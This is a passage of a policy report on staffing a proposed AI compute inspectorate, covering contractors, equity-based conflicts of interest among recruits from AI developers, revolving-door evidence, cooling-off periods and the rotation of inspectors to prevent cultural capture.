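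A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, would create a public registry in which AI auditors must enroll before doing certain audits, and would let members of the public report misconduct. A pooled fund could assign auditors at random from the registry. But enrollment is weak evidence of competence, so an inspectorate would still have to give contractors the same proficiency tests it gives its own staff.

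The European Union's AI Act comes closer to having government hire the expert. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and to appoint experts, who must be independent of AI providers, to do so on its behalf. The Commission itself can demand access to a model, including its source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. But the article covers access to models, not entry to data centers, so it would be of limited use in finding an undeclared run.

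A law that authorizes entry should mention contractors explicitly. In the early 1980s, two American appeals courts ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not send private contractors into factories under a clean-air law that referred only to its "authorized representatives", while a third ruled that it could. A developer that wanted to delay an inspection during a six-week pause could also argue that the law did not cover contractors, and the pause might end before a court decided.

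### Which tasks to contract out

Contractors are best suited to work whose quality someone else can test. For example, the inspectorate can check a new power meter by running a known training job, but it has no equally simple way to check whether it was right to accept an engineer's explanation. Some decisions should also stay with officials, however good the contractor is, because they use the state's power over a company. The division below is a judgment, since no AI inspectorate has tried it.

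| Task | Who should do it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Build and calibrate meters and detectors | Contractor | Inspectorate tests them with known training jobs |
| Prepare training exercises and proficiency tests | Contractor | Permanent staff keep the answers secret |
| Count chips and compare routine logs | Inspectors, with contractors for busy periods | Random assignment and back-checks |
| Estimate computation and review training code | Contractor's specialist with a permanent specialist | Both examine the evidence and record any disagreement |
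| Question engineers | Official, with a contractor advising | Official decides what to ask and whether to accept the answer |
| Choose sites, demand entry and obtain records | Official | Contractor gets no advance notice of surprise visits |
| Approve a run, or declare a breach or compliance | Official | Official can explain the technical basis |

"Declare compliance" belongs with officials because a false assurance can do as much harm as a missed violation.

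The government should pay for this work itself or through a pooled fund, and should bar contractors from inspecting any developer with which they have other significant business. Accenture, for example, could build meters but could not help inspect Anthropic while their joint business continues. The contract should give the inspectorate ownership of all readings and working papers, so a new contractor could take over without starting again.

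Contractors would also need strong security, because an evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and tried but failed to reach internal data through an exposed connection in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by requiring contractors to use the inspectorate's computers and keep developers' records on site.

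## Conflicts of interest when staff come from industry and return to it

An inspectorate's own employees can have a stake in the companies they inspect, just as contractors can. An engineer hired from an AI developer may still own its shares, and an inspector who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to upset it. This movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees, known as the revolving door, can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firms' interests instead of the public's.

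An inspectorate can't completely stop staff from moving between it and industry, because the developers and their suppliers employ most people with frontier-scale experience. Conflicts from owning shares in these companies are fairly easy to resolve, since an inspector can usually sell them. An inspector's hope of a future job in industry is harder to address because nobody else can see it.

### How shares conflict with inspection

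Developers pay their staff in equity, including shares, stock units and options. OpenAI also used to grant profit participation units, which entitled the holder to part of the company's future profits. All of these lose value when the company does badly, so they create much the same conflict for an inspector who holds them.

By Hill.com's estimates, the median Anthropic employee holds a little over $10 million in equity. If that person became an inspector and kept the shares, a 2% fall in the price would cost them about $200,000, roughly a year's pay at the American cap. By November 20, the shares were about 21% below their first trading price, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Even an honest inspector with that much to lose might accept a doubtful explanation for a strange log.

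The same shares could bias an inspection of a rival. If an inspector found that OpenAI had broken a pause, OpenAI's customers might move to Anthropic, or investors might expect stricter treatment of every developer. An inspector with Anthropic shares would gain in the first case and lose in the second, and has a conflict either way. Cluster engineers who never worked for a leading developer may have this problem too. A former Google engineer probably owns Google shares, and Google owns part of Anthropic.

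A few candidates have no equity at all. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before any of his equity vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. But a developer would probably object to him as an inspector, because he also wrote in his resignation post that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

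### What American law requires

The main American rule, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for federal employees to take part personally and substantially in a government matter that will affect their own financial interests. It also counts the interests of a spouse, a minor child, and any company with which the employee is negotiating a job. An inspector married to an OpenAI engineer who owns shares in the company could therefore not inspect OpenAI. The law requires a close causal link between the matter and the interest, so it would probably cover an inspection of the company's own data center but not general research on power meters.

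*§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), in the United States Code, also applies the ban to special government employees, including reservists and part-time experts. Under the statute's text on PocketLaw, the official who appoints an employee can waive the ban in writing, but only after full disclosure and only if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's integrity, so shares worth $10 million would be very unlikely to qualify.

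Regulations also generally let an employee work on a matter involving a publicly traded company while owning up to $15,000 of its shares, which is about 170 Anthropic shares at $88.30 each. This does not apply to shares in a private company such as OpenAI. Diversified investment funds are exempt, so inspectors could keep an ordinary retirement fund that includes some Nvidia shares.

Anyone with a larger holding has to sell it or stay out of the matters it affects (recusal). Recusal works well for an official who deals with hundreds of companies, but it would leave little work for an inspector who had to avoid one leading AI developer and every finding that might help or hurt it.

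A separate ethics regulation applies even to recruits who have no financial interests. Federal employees should normally avoid matters in which an employer they left within the past year is a party, unless their agency authorizes them to take part. The period is two years if the former employer gave them a special payment of more than $10,000 when they left. A developer that let a departing engineer keep unvested shares worth more than that could therefore keep the engineer from inspecting it for two years.

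### Selling shares and deferring the tax

Selling can produce a large tax bill, because early employees usually paid very little for shares that are now worth millions. The United States Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* lets federal employees who have to sell defer this tax. The employee requests a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before the sale, then has 60 days from the sale to put the proceeds into permitted investments, mainly US government bonds and diversified funds. Tax on the gain is due when the employee sells those investments.

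Suppose an engineer has Anthropic shares worth $3 million that cost $100,000. At a federal rate of 23.8%, selling them without a certificate would bring a tax bill of about $690,000:

($3,000,000 − $100,000) × 0.238 ≈ $690,000

With a certificate, an engineer who reinvested the full $3 million would owe no tax for now. An engineer who reinvested $2.5 million and spent the rest on a house would owe $119,000 now, on $500,000 of the gain.

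Deferral is valuable in itself, because the $690,000, invested at 5% a year, would earn about $149,000 over four years, before tax on the earnings. The engineer's wealth would also no longer depend on one company. Developers can't offer this benefit, so an inspectorate should mention it when it approaches people whose shares have already vested.

But the certificate has limits. Special government employees are not eligible, so a reservist would have to pay the tax to serve for a few weeks. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that short appointments make divestment unappealing in any case. The Office of Government Ethics also warns that the law doesn't cover some income from carrying out an ethics agreement, and it refuses certificates that would give someone an unfair benefit. The certificate probably wouldn't cover the income tax due when stock units vest, because that income is pay,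 not a gain from selling property.

### Shares that cannot be sold

Some recruits would be willing to sell their shares but unable to. One obstacle is the lock-up, a waiting period for Anthropic's existing shareholders. MarketWatch's account of the prospectus describes staged releases, starting with up to 303 million shares on December 15 and continuing over the next year, so some holders may wait longer than the 180 days reported for most. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days.

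After two early opportunities to sell, most current employees must also use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Many will have to wait 60 days between setting up a plan and the first sale. A recruit could set up a plan before resigning, which would prevent the new inspector from timing sales around an inspection, but the conflict of interest would remain until the last share was sold.

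OpenAI's shares are a harder case because they have no public market, so employees mostly sell through offers the company organizes. In August, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), which dates the previous sale to October 2025. If the company lists late in 2027 with a six-month lock-up, someone who left today might not be able to sell all their shares until 2028.

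In the meantime, the company would decide when the inspector could sell, how much and at what price. An inspector might reasonably worry that a harsh report would affect whether they were invited to the next sale. Options are worse, because the holder often can't sell them at all and may need a lot of cash to turn them into shares.

The government could buy the shares, but it would then own part of a company it was inspecting. A simpler solution is to hire these engineers and, until they can sell, give them work that doesn't affect any particular developer, such as teaching the basic course, writing proficiency tests or improving detectors. A new inspectorate would need several people for this work in its first year anyway.

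### What recruits from industry bring

A public body can gain a lot by hiring from industry. At Britain's AI Security Institute, the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with this background know what records a developer keeps and which internal team to ask about them. Technical recruits may also be more willing to join an organization whose leaders they already respect.

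The institute needs the companies' cooperation to test their models, and its leaders' contacts there probably help. Such contacts would be more awkward in an inspectorate, because an inspector might have to tell a former colleague that his explanation was false. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the British intelligence agency GCHQ rather than from industry. An inspectorate could similarly put a career official in charge of enforcement while recruits from industry led the technical work.

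In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, to direct the American testing center. He was removed after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. The administration was then in a legal fight with the company over military uses of its models. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still completing the hiring process when the Commerce Department picked someone else.

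Chris Fall, who directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had previously run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. He resigned after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center still had no permanent director in November.

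If the Post's account is right, Burns lost the job because of a political dispute with his former employer, not because of any shares he owned. Another engineer might now hesitate to give up millions in unvested equity for a job that could disappear within days. An inspectorate should publish in advance which ties disqualify a candidate and which ones the candidate can resolve by selling shares or waiting.

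### Two predictions about officials who plan to leave

Economists have two main theories of how the prospect of a job in industry affects officials. The leniency theory is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. The expertise theory is that they work harder and enforce the rules more strictly, because firms pay more for people who have shown they understand the rules.

Some evidence from banking suggests that companies hire regulators for their expertise. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used a large collection of public résumés to track American bank regulators' moves to and from private jobs, and compared these moves with enforcement actions in different states. If regulators earned jobs through leniency, more of them should leave for industry when enforcement is weak. Instead, more left when enforcement was intense,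 perhaps because banks then needed people who understood the regulators. Regulators were also staying for shorter periods than before, especially those with more education.

This evidence is indirect, because flows of staff across a state can't show whether any particular examiner favored a future employer. The study also raises the concern that officials who gain by knowing complicated rules have some reason to make them complicated. In an AI inspectorate, this could lead to record-keeping requirements that companies would need former inspectors to explain.

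deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues looked at individual cases in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed 336 lawyers at the SEC, the US securities regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Their measures of strictness included the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the case named the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally achieved tougher results. The researchers did find some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Better lawyers may also both win more and receive more job offers, so the study can't prove that the hope of a job made anyone work harder.

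Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, compared patent examiners' decisions on applications from firms that later hired them with those on other applications. Examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to their future employers. They also favored other firms that might plausibly have hired them, which suggests that the hope of a job alone affected decisions. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, so the extra approvals don't seem to have gone to unusually good applications.

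### Which result would apply to AI inspectors

The results probably differ because the two kinds of employer could observe different things and wanted different things. An SEC lawyer wins a case in public, and a law firm, which is not the company the lawyer sued, can advertise the win to clients. A patent examiner makes many decisions that few outsiders notice, and the firm handling an application benefits directly when the decision is favorable.

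AI inspectors look more like patent examiners in these respects. Most of their findings would be confidential, so another developer would have trouble learning that an inspector had been exceptionally thorough. The inspected company would know how strict the inspector had been, and it could be the inspector's next employer. Because there are few leading developers, an inspector who annoyed two of them might lose access to a large share of the best-paid jobs.

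Developers would value expertise too, especially if they needed people who could prepare records that pass inspection. An engineer they wanted mainly for skill in running large clusters would also have little reason to do them favors. So leniency seems the more likely problem for an AI inspectorate, but the evidence is too indirect for us to be confident.

An inspectorate could test whether its analysts are more likely to miss violations at companies that later hire them. Earlier proposals included slipping altered records into analysts' normal work. The test team could put different developers' names on similar records, then compare how often analysts missed a hidden run at their eventual employer and at other companies. If the true miss rates were 40% at the eventual employer and 20% elsewhere, the inspectorate would need about 80 tests of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the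 difference. If six analysts a year left for developers, and each had taken five tests with the future employer's name on them, collecting 80 of those tests would take nearly three years.

Better scores on ordinary proficiency tests wouldn't show whether conflicts of interest affect inspections, because an inspector can become more skilled and still choose not to look very hard at one company.

### How former inspectors helped KPMG

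Inspectors who move to industry can do harm even if they were strict, because they know what the regulator plans to do next. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had done badly in inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. In 2015 the firm hired Brian Sweet, who had helped lead the PCAOB's inspections of KPMG. He copied confidential material before leaving the PCAOB and told senior partners at KPMG which of its audits the regulator planned to examine.

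The leaks continued after Sweet left. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB employee who moved to KPMG, passed on information from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the regulator and was looking for a job at the firm. In early 2017 Wada supplied the confidential list of that year's inspections. KPMG partners used the leaked information to have audits reviewed again before the inspectors arrived, so the inspections no longer showed how good the firm's normal work was. The scheme ended after someone at KPMG reported it internally.

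KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle with the SEC over the leaks and a separate scandal in which its staff cheated on training exams. Prosecutors also won convictions against Wada and a senior KPMG partner, but courts overturned them after a ruling in another case that a regulator's confidential information was not "property" under the fraud laws the prosecutors had used. An inspectorate's founding law should therefore make it a specific crime to leak an inspection plan.

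A list of upcoming visits would help an AI developer even more than such a list helped KPMG, because the developer could move a forbidden run to a building not on the list, whereas KPMG could only revise audits it had already finished.

Making Sweet wait a year before joining KPMG would have made much of his information too old to use, but it wouldn't have stopped Wada, who still worked for the regulator. So an inspectorate also needs to limit what each employee knows. Inspectors need to know only where to travel next. The inspectorate could choose sites at random a day or two before each visit, record who opens the schedule, and choose again whenever someone with access announces that they are leaving.

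### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a set time after leaving office when former officials may not work for firms they oversaw. American bank examiners have had one since a scandal at Riggs Bank. The examiner in charge of Riggs advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering, then took a senior job there in 2002. Congress responded with a one-year ban in 2004.

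The ban applies to senior examiners who had continuing, broad responsibility for a particular bank for at least two of their last twelve months in government. For a year after leaving, they can't take paid work from that bank or its parent company, even as consultants. A violator can be fined up to $250,000 and barred from the banking industry for up to five years.

A rule that temporarily bars inspectors from joining companies they inspected in their final year would restrict AI inspectors much more than it restricts bank examiners. A bank examiner can still join any of the thousands of other banks, but an AI inspector who had worked at three leading developers' sites that year would lose access to three of perhaps five suitable employers. The inspectorate would probably have to pay people during the waiting period.

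The inspectorate could afford this for a small group. The earlier example had six specialists on $600,000 and 34 other staff on $200,000, for a total of $10.4 million a year. If specialists stayed four years on average, 1.5 would leave each year, and paying each of them for another year would cost $900,000. Covering the other 34 as well would add about $1.4 million if they stayed five years on average. Together, these payments would equal about 22% of the pay budget. The inspectorate would pay less if it covered only people who had an offer from a developer.

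The ban would cost the specialists more. The London engineer in the earlier example could earn £675,000 a year in salary and equity from a developer, compared with £145,000 as an inspector. The table illustrates what bans of different lengths would cost that engineer after four years of service, assuming the engineer wants to return to a developer and does no other work during the ban.

| Ban | Income lost | Loss per year of service |
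|---|---|---|
| Six months at inspector's salary | £265,000 | £66,000 |
| One year at inspector's salary | £530,000 | £133,000 |
| One year without pay | £675,000 | £169,000 |
| Two years at inspector's salary | £1,060,000 | £265,000 |
| Two years without pay | £1,350,000 | £338,000 |

A one-year unpaid ban would cost the engineer more than the whole salary earned as an inspector. Even a paid ban of that length would take away most of what the job was worth. A two-year ban would also leave the engineer's knowledge of chips and training methods two years out of date, so a developer might offer a lower salary or no job.

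A long ban on returning to developers would favor recruits who never plan to return. That might suit the site inspector posts, which cluster engineers from universities and national laboratories could fill. It would do more harm than good for the specialist posts, where the inspectorate already has very few candidates.

There is good evidence that officials notice these rules. Another American law restricts senior officials from contacting their former agency for a year after they leave if their basic pay is above a threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that an unusual number of federal salaries were just below that threshold. They estimated that in powerful agencies dealing with high-paying industries, about a third of regulators held their pay down to avoid the restriction, giving up about 5% of their potential earnings. The threshold is about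 $197,000 in 2026, so an inspectorate's highly paid specialists would normally be above it.

That restriction is also much weaker than the bank examiners' ban. It covers contact with the old agency but not behind-the-scenes work, so a former AI inspector who joins a developer could explain from the first day how inspectors search for hidden runs.

A paid one-year ban on moving to industry seems a reasonable compromise for anyone who has recently seen a developer's training code or the inspectorate's visit schedule. Six months would probably be enough for most site inspectors, since the visits they knew about would be over by then. The ban should cover the companies they inspected and, for those who saw a developer's training code, that developer's competitors.

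### Other ways to limit the conflict

An inspectorate could hold back part of each inspector's pay as a deferred bonus. If it kept 10% of a specialist's $600,000 salary until two years after departure, four years of service would build up $240,000. The inspectorate would do better to make the bonus depend on the quality of the inspector's work than on whether they join a developer, because few people would be deterred by losing money that the developer could easily replace with a signing bonus. It could recheck a sample of inspections from the inspector's final year and withhold the bonus if they were plainly careless. A developer could still replace the money, but it would look bad compensating someone who had failed to inspect it properly.

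Recusal during job talks is less burdensome and covers the period when the temptation is strongest. American law already requires it, and senior officials must tell their ethics office within three business days of starting negotiations. An inspectorate should extend that reporting duty to all its inspectors. Under such a rule, Wada would have had to report his interest in a job at KPMG and would have lost access to the KPMG files, although someone prepared to leak the list might well have ignored the rule.

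A developer could also abuse recusal by approaching several specialists about jobs just before an important inspection. Losing two specialists for a month would be a serious problem for an inspectorate with only six. Federal ethics rules reduce this risk because an official who immediately rejects an unsolicited approach does not have to be recused. Inspectors should report these approaches too, so that the inspectorate can see whether they cluster just before inspections.

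Publishing inspectors' job moves would be the cheapest measure. The inspectorate could list each departing inspector's next employer and the companies they inspected in the previous two years. Researchers could then look for the pattern that Tabakovic and Wollmann found, and journalists could ask about suspicious cases. But publication alone would have little force. Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments published its advice on senior officials' new jobs for years but could not punish anyone who ignored it, and the government closed it in October 2025.

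## Rotating inspectors so that they stay independent of the site

An inspector who owns no shares and wants no job in industry can still lose independence. After a few years of working beside a company's engineers, the inspector may come to share their view of what is normal. Researchers call this cultural capture. The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors to another site or company after a fixed time. The drawback is that each new inspector has to learn the site.

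### How inspectors come to share a company's view

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the risk of capture among bank examiners in *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). The report describes cultural capture, in which values shared by regulators and companies make supervision less objective. Regulators may also come to value their relationships with a company's staff and avoid decisions that could damage those relationships.

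*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes three ways this can happen. People trust members of their own group more than outsiders. They defer to people with high status, even when the status has nothing to do with the question. And they want people they see regularly to think well of them.

Kwak, a law professor, draws on experiments to show how little it takes for people to favor members of their own group or people of higher status. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than other officers, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another experiment, researchers labeled some players "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. When a bank executive introduced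 himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," despite working for the bank's main regulator, which kept staff on the premises.

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when regulators resemble the people they regulate, know them socially and admire them, when the industry has a notable social purpose, and when the issues are technically complex. All of these conditions could apply to AI. An inspector who used to train models may have studied with the developer's engineers and may believe that the company is trying to make AI safe. Suppose the engineers have explained forty unusual computing jobs as benchmarks run after a repair, and were right every time. The inspector may accept the same explanation for the next one without checking whether anyone kept the checkpoints.

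Some of this trust is reasonable, because an inspector who fully investigated every benchmark would have little time for anything else. That makes cultural capture very hard to prove. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on regulators' social ties are hard to find. According to ProMarket, Kwak also thinks cultural capture has become less prevalent. GAO examined the bank regulator's safeguards but did not try to establish whether particular examiners had lost their independence. The case for rotation therefore depends on a plausible risk and some indirect evidence.

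### How long other inspectorates let people stay

Since starting its resident inspector program in 1978, the NRC has repeatedly changed its limit on how long an inspector may stay at one plant. Most of the history below comes from *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997).

| Year | Limit at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
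| 1980 | 3 years | Congress worried that frequent contact would make inspectors less objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | Many inspectors were leaving, partly because moving was so expensive |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO warned that forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | The NRC wanted objectivity, a fresh look at each plant and experienced staff for its other offices |
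| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | Suspending the five-year rule for two years would save $1.75 million |
| 2025 | 10 years | The NRC still had trouble filling the posts |

The NRC lengthened the limit mostly to solve staffing and budget problems, without new evidence that longer postings were safe. Callan thought the five-year rule had helped keep inspectors objective, but gave no measurements. Safford records that the 2025 decision requires a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but the decision does not mention the change's effect on objectivity.

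In a vote published by the NRC, Commissioner Hanson blamed the staffing problems partly on the seven-year rule, because it forced residents to move. The commission also told managers to let residents who finish a posting work remotely for up to three years, so that they don't have to relocate immediately. In June 2026, the NRC (2026) extended the ten-year limit to residents at nuclear fuel facilities and added guidance on objectivity. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had already investigated inconsistent guidance on residents' postings and objectivity.

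A limit on time at one site may have little effect if most inspectors leave long before they reach it. In November 1997, the NRC's resident inspectors had spent an average of 1.4 years at their current site, and senior residents 2.1 years. These postings were still under way, so their full lengths were longer. But 22% of resident staff had left the program in the previous fiscal year, twice the share of three years earlier. The NRC was then in more danger of losing inspectors who knew a plant than of keeping them there too long.

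Bank examiners have a different rule. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks in 2018. The lead examiner at each bank had to move to another bank every five years. Managers who led smaller teams had to change position every ten years, but could take another position at the same bank and stay there for up to ten more years. The rule covered only 23.2% of the staff in large-bank supervision, because the rest were under a union agreement that did not include it.

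The OCC's rotation rule concentrates on the people who make the main decisions. This makes sense for banks, where a lead examiner reviews other people's findings. In a data center, an ordinary site inspector may be the only person who sees a particular log, so a rotation rule for data centers should cover every inspector with a long posting at one site.

International inspectorates limit how long people can work for them in total. The OPCW, which inspects chemical weapons sites and chemical plants, normally lets staff serve for up to seven years. The aim was to keep bringing in new people instead of building a permanent career service. But the limit also forced out inspectors whose knowledge was very hard to replace, because few people had worked with chemical weapons. The OPCW responded by extending some contracts and later rehiring former inspectors.

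The IAEA also normally limits professional staff to about seven years of service, and its founding statute requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum. The agency makes exceptions for people whose skills it needs for longer.

A strict seven-year limit would be a poor choice for an AI inspectorate. The inspectorate would have to replace at least a seventh of its staff every year, or about six people out of forty, and train each replacement for 12 to 18 months. Inspectors would also have to look for another job by their seventh year, quite possibly with a developer. The limit would still let an inspector spend all seven years at one site. Moving inspectors between sites addresses cultural capture more directly and keeps their expertise in the inspectorate.

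### Whether fresh eyes find more

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported about 13% to 18% more violations than inspectors making a second visit. The difference was larger when the previous inspector had visited the restaurant more often. It arose partly because inspectors differ in strictness and partly because people notice more the first time they see a place.

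The result probably applies to simple checks, such as comparing racks with a floor plan. It applies less well to reading logs, because an inspector can understand a new kitchen in minutes but may need months to understand a cluster. The study therefore measures the benefit of rotation in a setting where a new inspector has little to learn. It might also understate the effect of familiarity, because a restaurant inspector visits a few times a year and a resident inspector is on site every day.

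*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) reports that, among plants inspected by the US Food and Drug Administration, later product recalls were more likely when the same investigator kept returning. These plants are technically complex, so the comparison with data centers is closer. Recalls are also a better measure than reported violations, since a new investigator might just write down more trivial faults. But the investigators were looking mainly for poor quality, whereas an operator breaking a pause would be deliberately hiding something.

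Adding a second inspector may be another way to get a fresh view of a site. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2016) found that larger teams inspecting offshore oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico imposed more severe penalties. Cultural capture was an obvious risk in this industry. Kwak quotes an employee of the regulator's Louisiana office who said that almost all of its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with the companies' staff all their lives.

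An inspector may find it easier to penalize a friend's employer when a colleague is watching, and a larger team can examine more equipment. Either is a reason to send at least two people to a data center.

### How long a posting should last

Suppose a qualified inspector needs six months to learn a particular cluster. A two-year posting then loses a quarter of its time to learning, and a five-year posting a tenth:

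6 ÷ 24 months = 25%

6 ÷ 60 months = 10%

The six-month figure is an assumption. GAO found in 1983 that nuclear inspectors typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant fully. If inspectors took a year to learn a cluster, the losses would be 50% and 20%.

The calculation also assumes that the cluster stays the same, which is unlikely over five years. An operator may install new chips, change the network or adopt new training methods, so even an experienced resident would have to learn parts of the site again. The last column below assumes that the operator rebuilds much of the cluster every two years, that a resident needs two months to learn the changes, and that each posting begins just after a rebuild. All the figures are illustrative.

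| Posting | Time lost if the cluster never changes | Time lost with a rebuild every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 25% |
| 3 years | 17% | 22% |
| 4 years | 13% | 17% |
| 5 years | 10% | 17% |
| 7 years | 7% | 14% |
| 10 years | 5% | 12% |

Rebuilds reduce the advantage of long postings because they make part of what a resident knows obsolete. In this example, extending a posting from two years to four saves a third of the learning time, but extending it from four to five saves nothing. The inspectorate should try to schedule moves just after a rebuild, when the departing resident's knowledge is least useful.

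The saving from a longer posting has to be compared with how much less a familiar inspector notices. In the simpler case without rebuilds, an inspector on a two-year posting works at full strength for 75% of the time. Suppose that, on a five-year posting, the inspector finds a fraction *d* less in the last three years. The five-year posting then delivers:

(18 + 36 × (1 − *d*)) ÷ 60

This equals 75% when *d* is 25%. By Jin and Lee's figures, familiar inspectors reported roughly 11% to 15% fewer violations than new ones. With a loss of 15%, the five-year posting would yield 81% and a four-year posting 80%, both better than a two-year posting.

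That comparison treats all violations as equally important. A resident who still finds every mislabeled rack, but accepts a false explanation for one hidden training run, has failed at the main task. Nobody knows how quickly the ability to recognize false explanations declines. Because a four-year posting loses almost nothing compared with a five-year one, about four years seems a reasonable limit, with a review after two years that a manager could use to move someone early. The NRC also normally keeps residents in place for at least three years, unless the resident agrees to move or the agency needs to reassign them.

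Rotation should require inspectors to relocate as little as possible. In the NRC's experience, forced relocation has been one of the main reasons people leave or never apply. In 1983 the agency estimated that moving cost the average resident inspector about $7,700 beyond what the government reimbursed. An AI inspectorate could base inspectors in a city within reach of several data centers and rotate them among those sites. But an inspector who moved to another data center owned by the same developer would still deal with many of the same managers. Every second move should therefore be to a different developer, with strict confidentiality rules to protect the secrets the inspector saw at the first.

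Rotation also does little about two of the three influences that Kwak describes. It ends an inspector's relationships with the site's engineers, but a replacement from the same universities and companies will identify with those engineers from the first day and may admire them just as much. The inspectorate can reduce that risk by mixing backgrounds, for example by pairing an engineer who used to work for a developer with someone from a national laboratory.

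### Pairs, visiting teams and headquarters review

Staggering the terms of two resident inspectors is the simplest way to combine a new perspective with knowledge of the site. If each serves four years and they start two years apart, a new inspector arrives every two years while the other already knows the site. Assuming a new inspector takes six months to learn the site, both know it for 18 months of every 24. If both started together, neither would know it for the first six months of every four-year term.

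When a new inspector is paired with an experienced resident, the resident may teach the newcomer to think like the company. Hearing that "they always do that" is useful when a power supply is noisy, but dangerous when the remark is about unnamed computing jobs. The newcomer could spend the first month writing down everything that looks odd and send the list to headquarters before hearing the resident's explanations.

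A second resident also covers illness and holidays. At nuclear fuel facilities with only one resident, the NRC allows up to ten consecutive working days without an inspector. That would be far too long at a large AI data center during a pause, because in two weeks the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform nearly ten times as many operations as the draft treaty allows for a training run.

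Visiting teams have weaker ties to a site than resident inspectors do because they leave after each inspection. They can also compare explanations from different developers. The frontier-scale specialists would have to work this way anyway, since there are too few of them to station at every site. If two of the six specialists visited each of ten sites twice a year, for ten days at a time, the visits would take 400 working days, about 30% of the 1,320 that all six have in a year. But visitors know little about a building's history, and they may depend on the resident inspectors or the operator to tell them where to look.

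Headquarters reviewers are furthest from the company and can read reports from every site, but they can assess only what the residents record. GAO found a serious weakness in record-keeping at the OCC, where examination teams had to delete drafts of important documents and did not have to record the internal discussions behind major decisions, so a reviewer could not tell whether a manager had removed a criticism that an examiner proposed.

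The OCC objected that recording these discussions would take time away from examining banks. According to GAO, it later changed its template so that examiners must explain why a proposed criticism did not appear in the final letter to the bank. An AI inspectorate should adopt this rule from the start. Inspectors would write a few sentences for each dropped finding, and headquarters would have a list of the explanations that resident inspectors had accepted. The draft treaty forbids removing the operator's data from the site, but inspectors could still send their own conclusions.

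Another option is to separate inspectors physically from the people they inspect. An international review of the OCC in 2013 warned that examiners could "get stale" and become too familiar with a bank's middle managers. It recommended moving teams to shared OCC offices where feasible. The OCC started to do this but reversed the plan in 2017 because its head considered it impractical. AI inspectors have to be near the machines for some tasks, but they could analyze records and eat lunch in a separate office.

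Of these arrangements, staggered pairs and visiting teams seem the most important, because both have another person examine the original evidence. Headquarters review requires few resources, so it can be added to them. None of these arrangements requires the inspectorate to know which inspectors have been captured.

### Warning signs

In 2019, the OCC's risk office assessed the danger of capture using only the tone of news coverage about the agency and whether examiners were rotating on time. The tone of coverage depends largely on journalists, and on-time rotation shows only that managers are following the rule. The OCC has since added ethics problems among departing staff as a measure. An AI inspectorate could use more direct signs of capture, such as those proposed below.

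| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A resident reports fewer discrepancies each year | The operator has fixed its problems | Send a visiting team that has not read the resident's reports |
| Visitors find things that residents missed | The visitors have better instruments | Have both examine the same records separately |
| Formal findings become informal advice | The remaining problems are minor | Compare how other sites treat the same problem |
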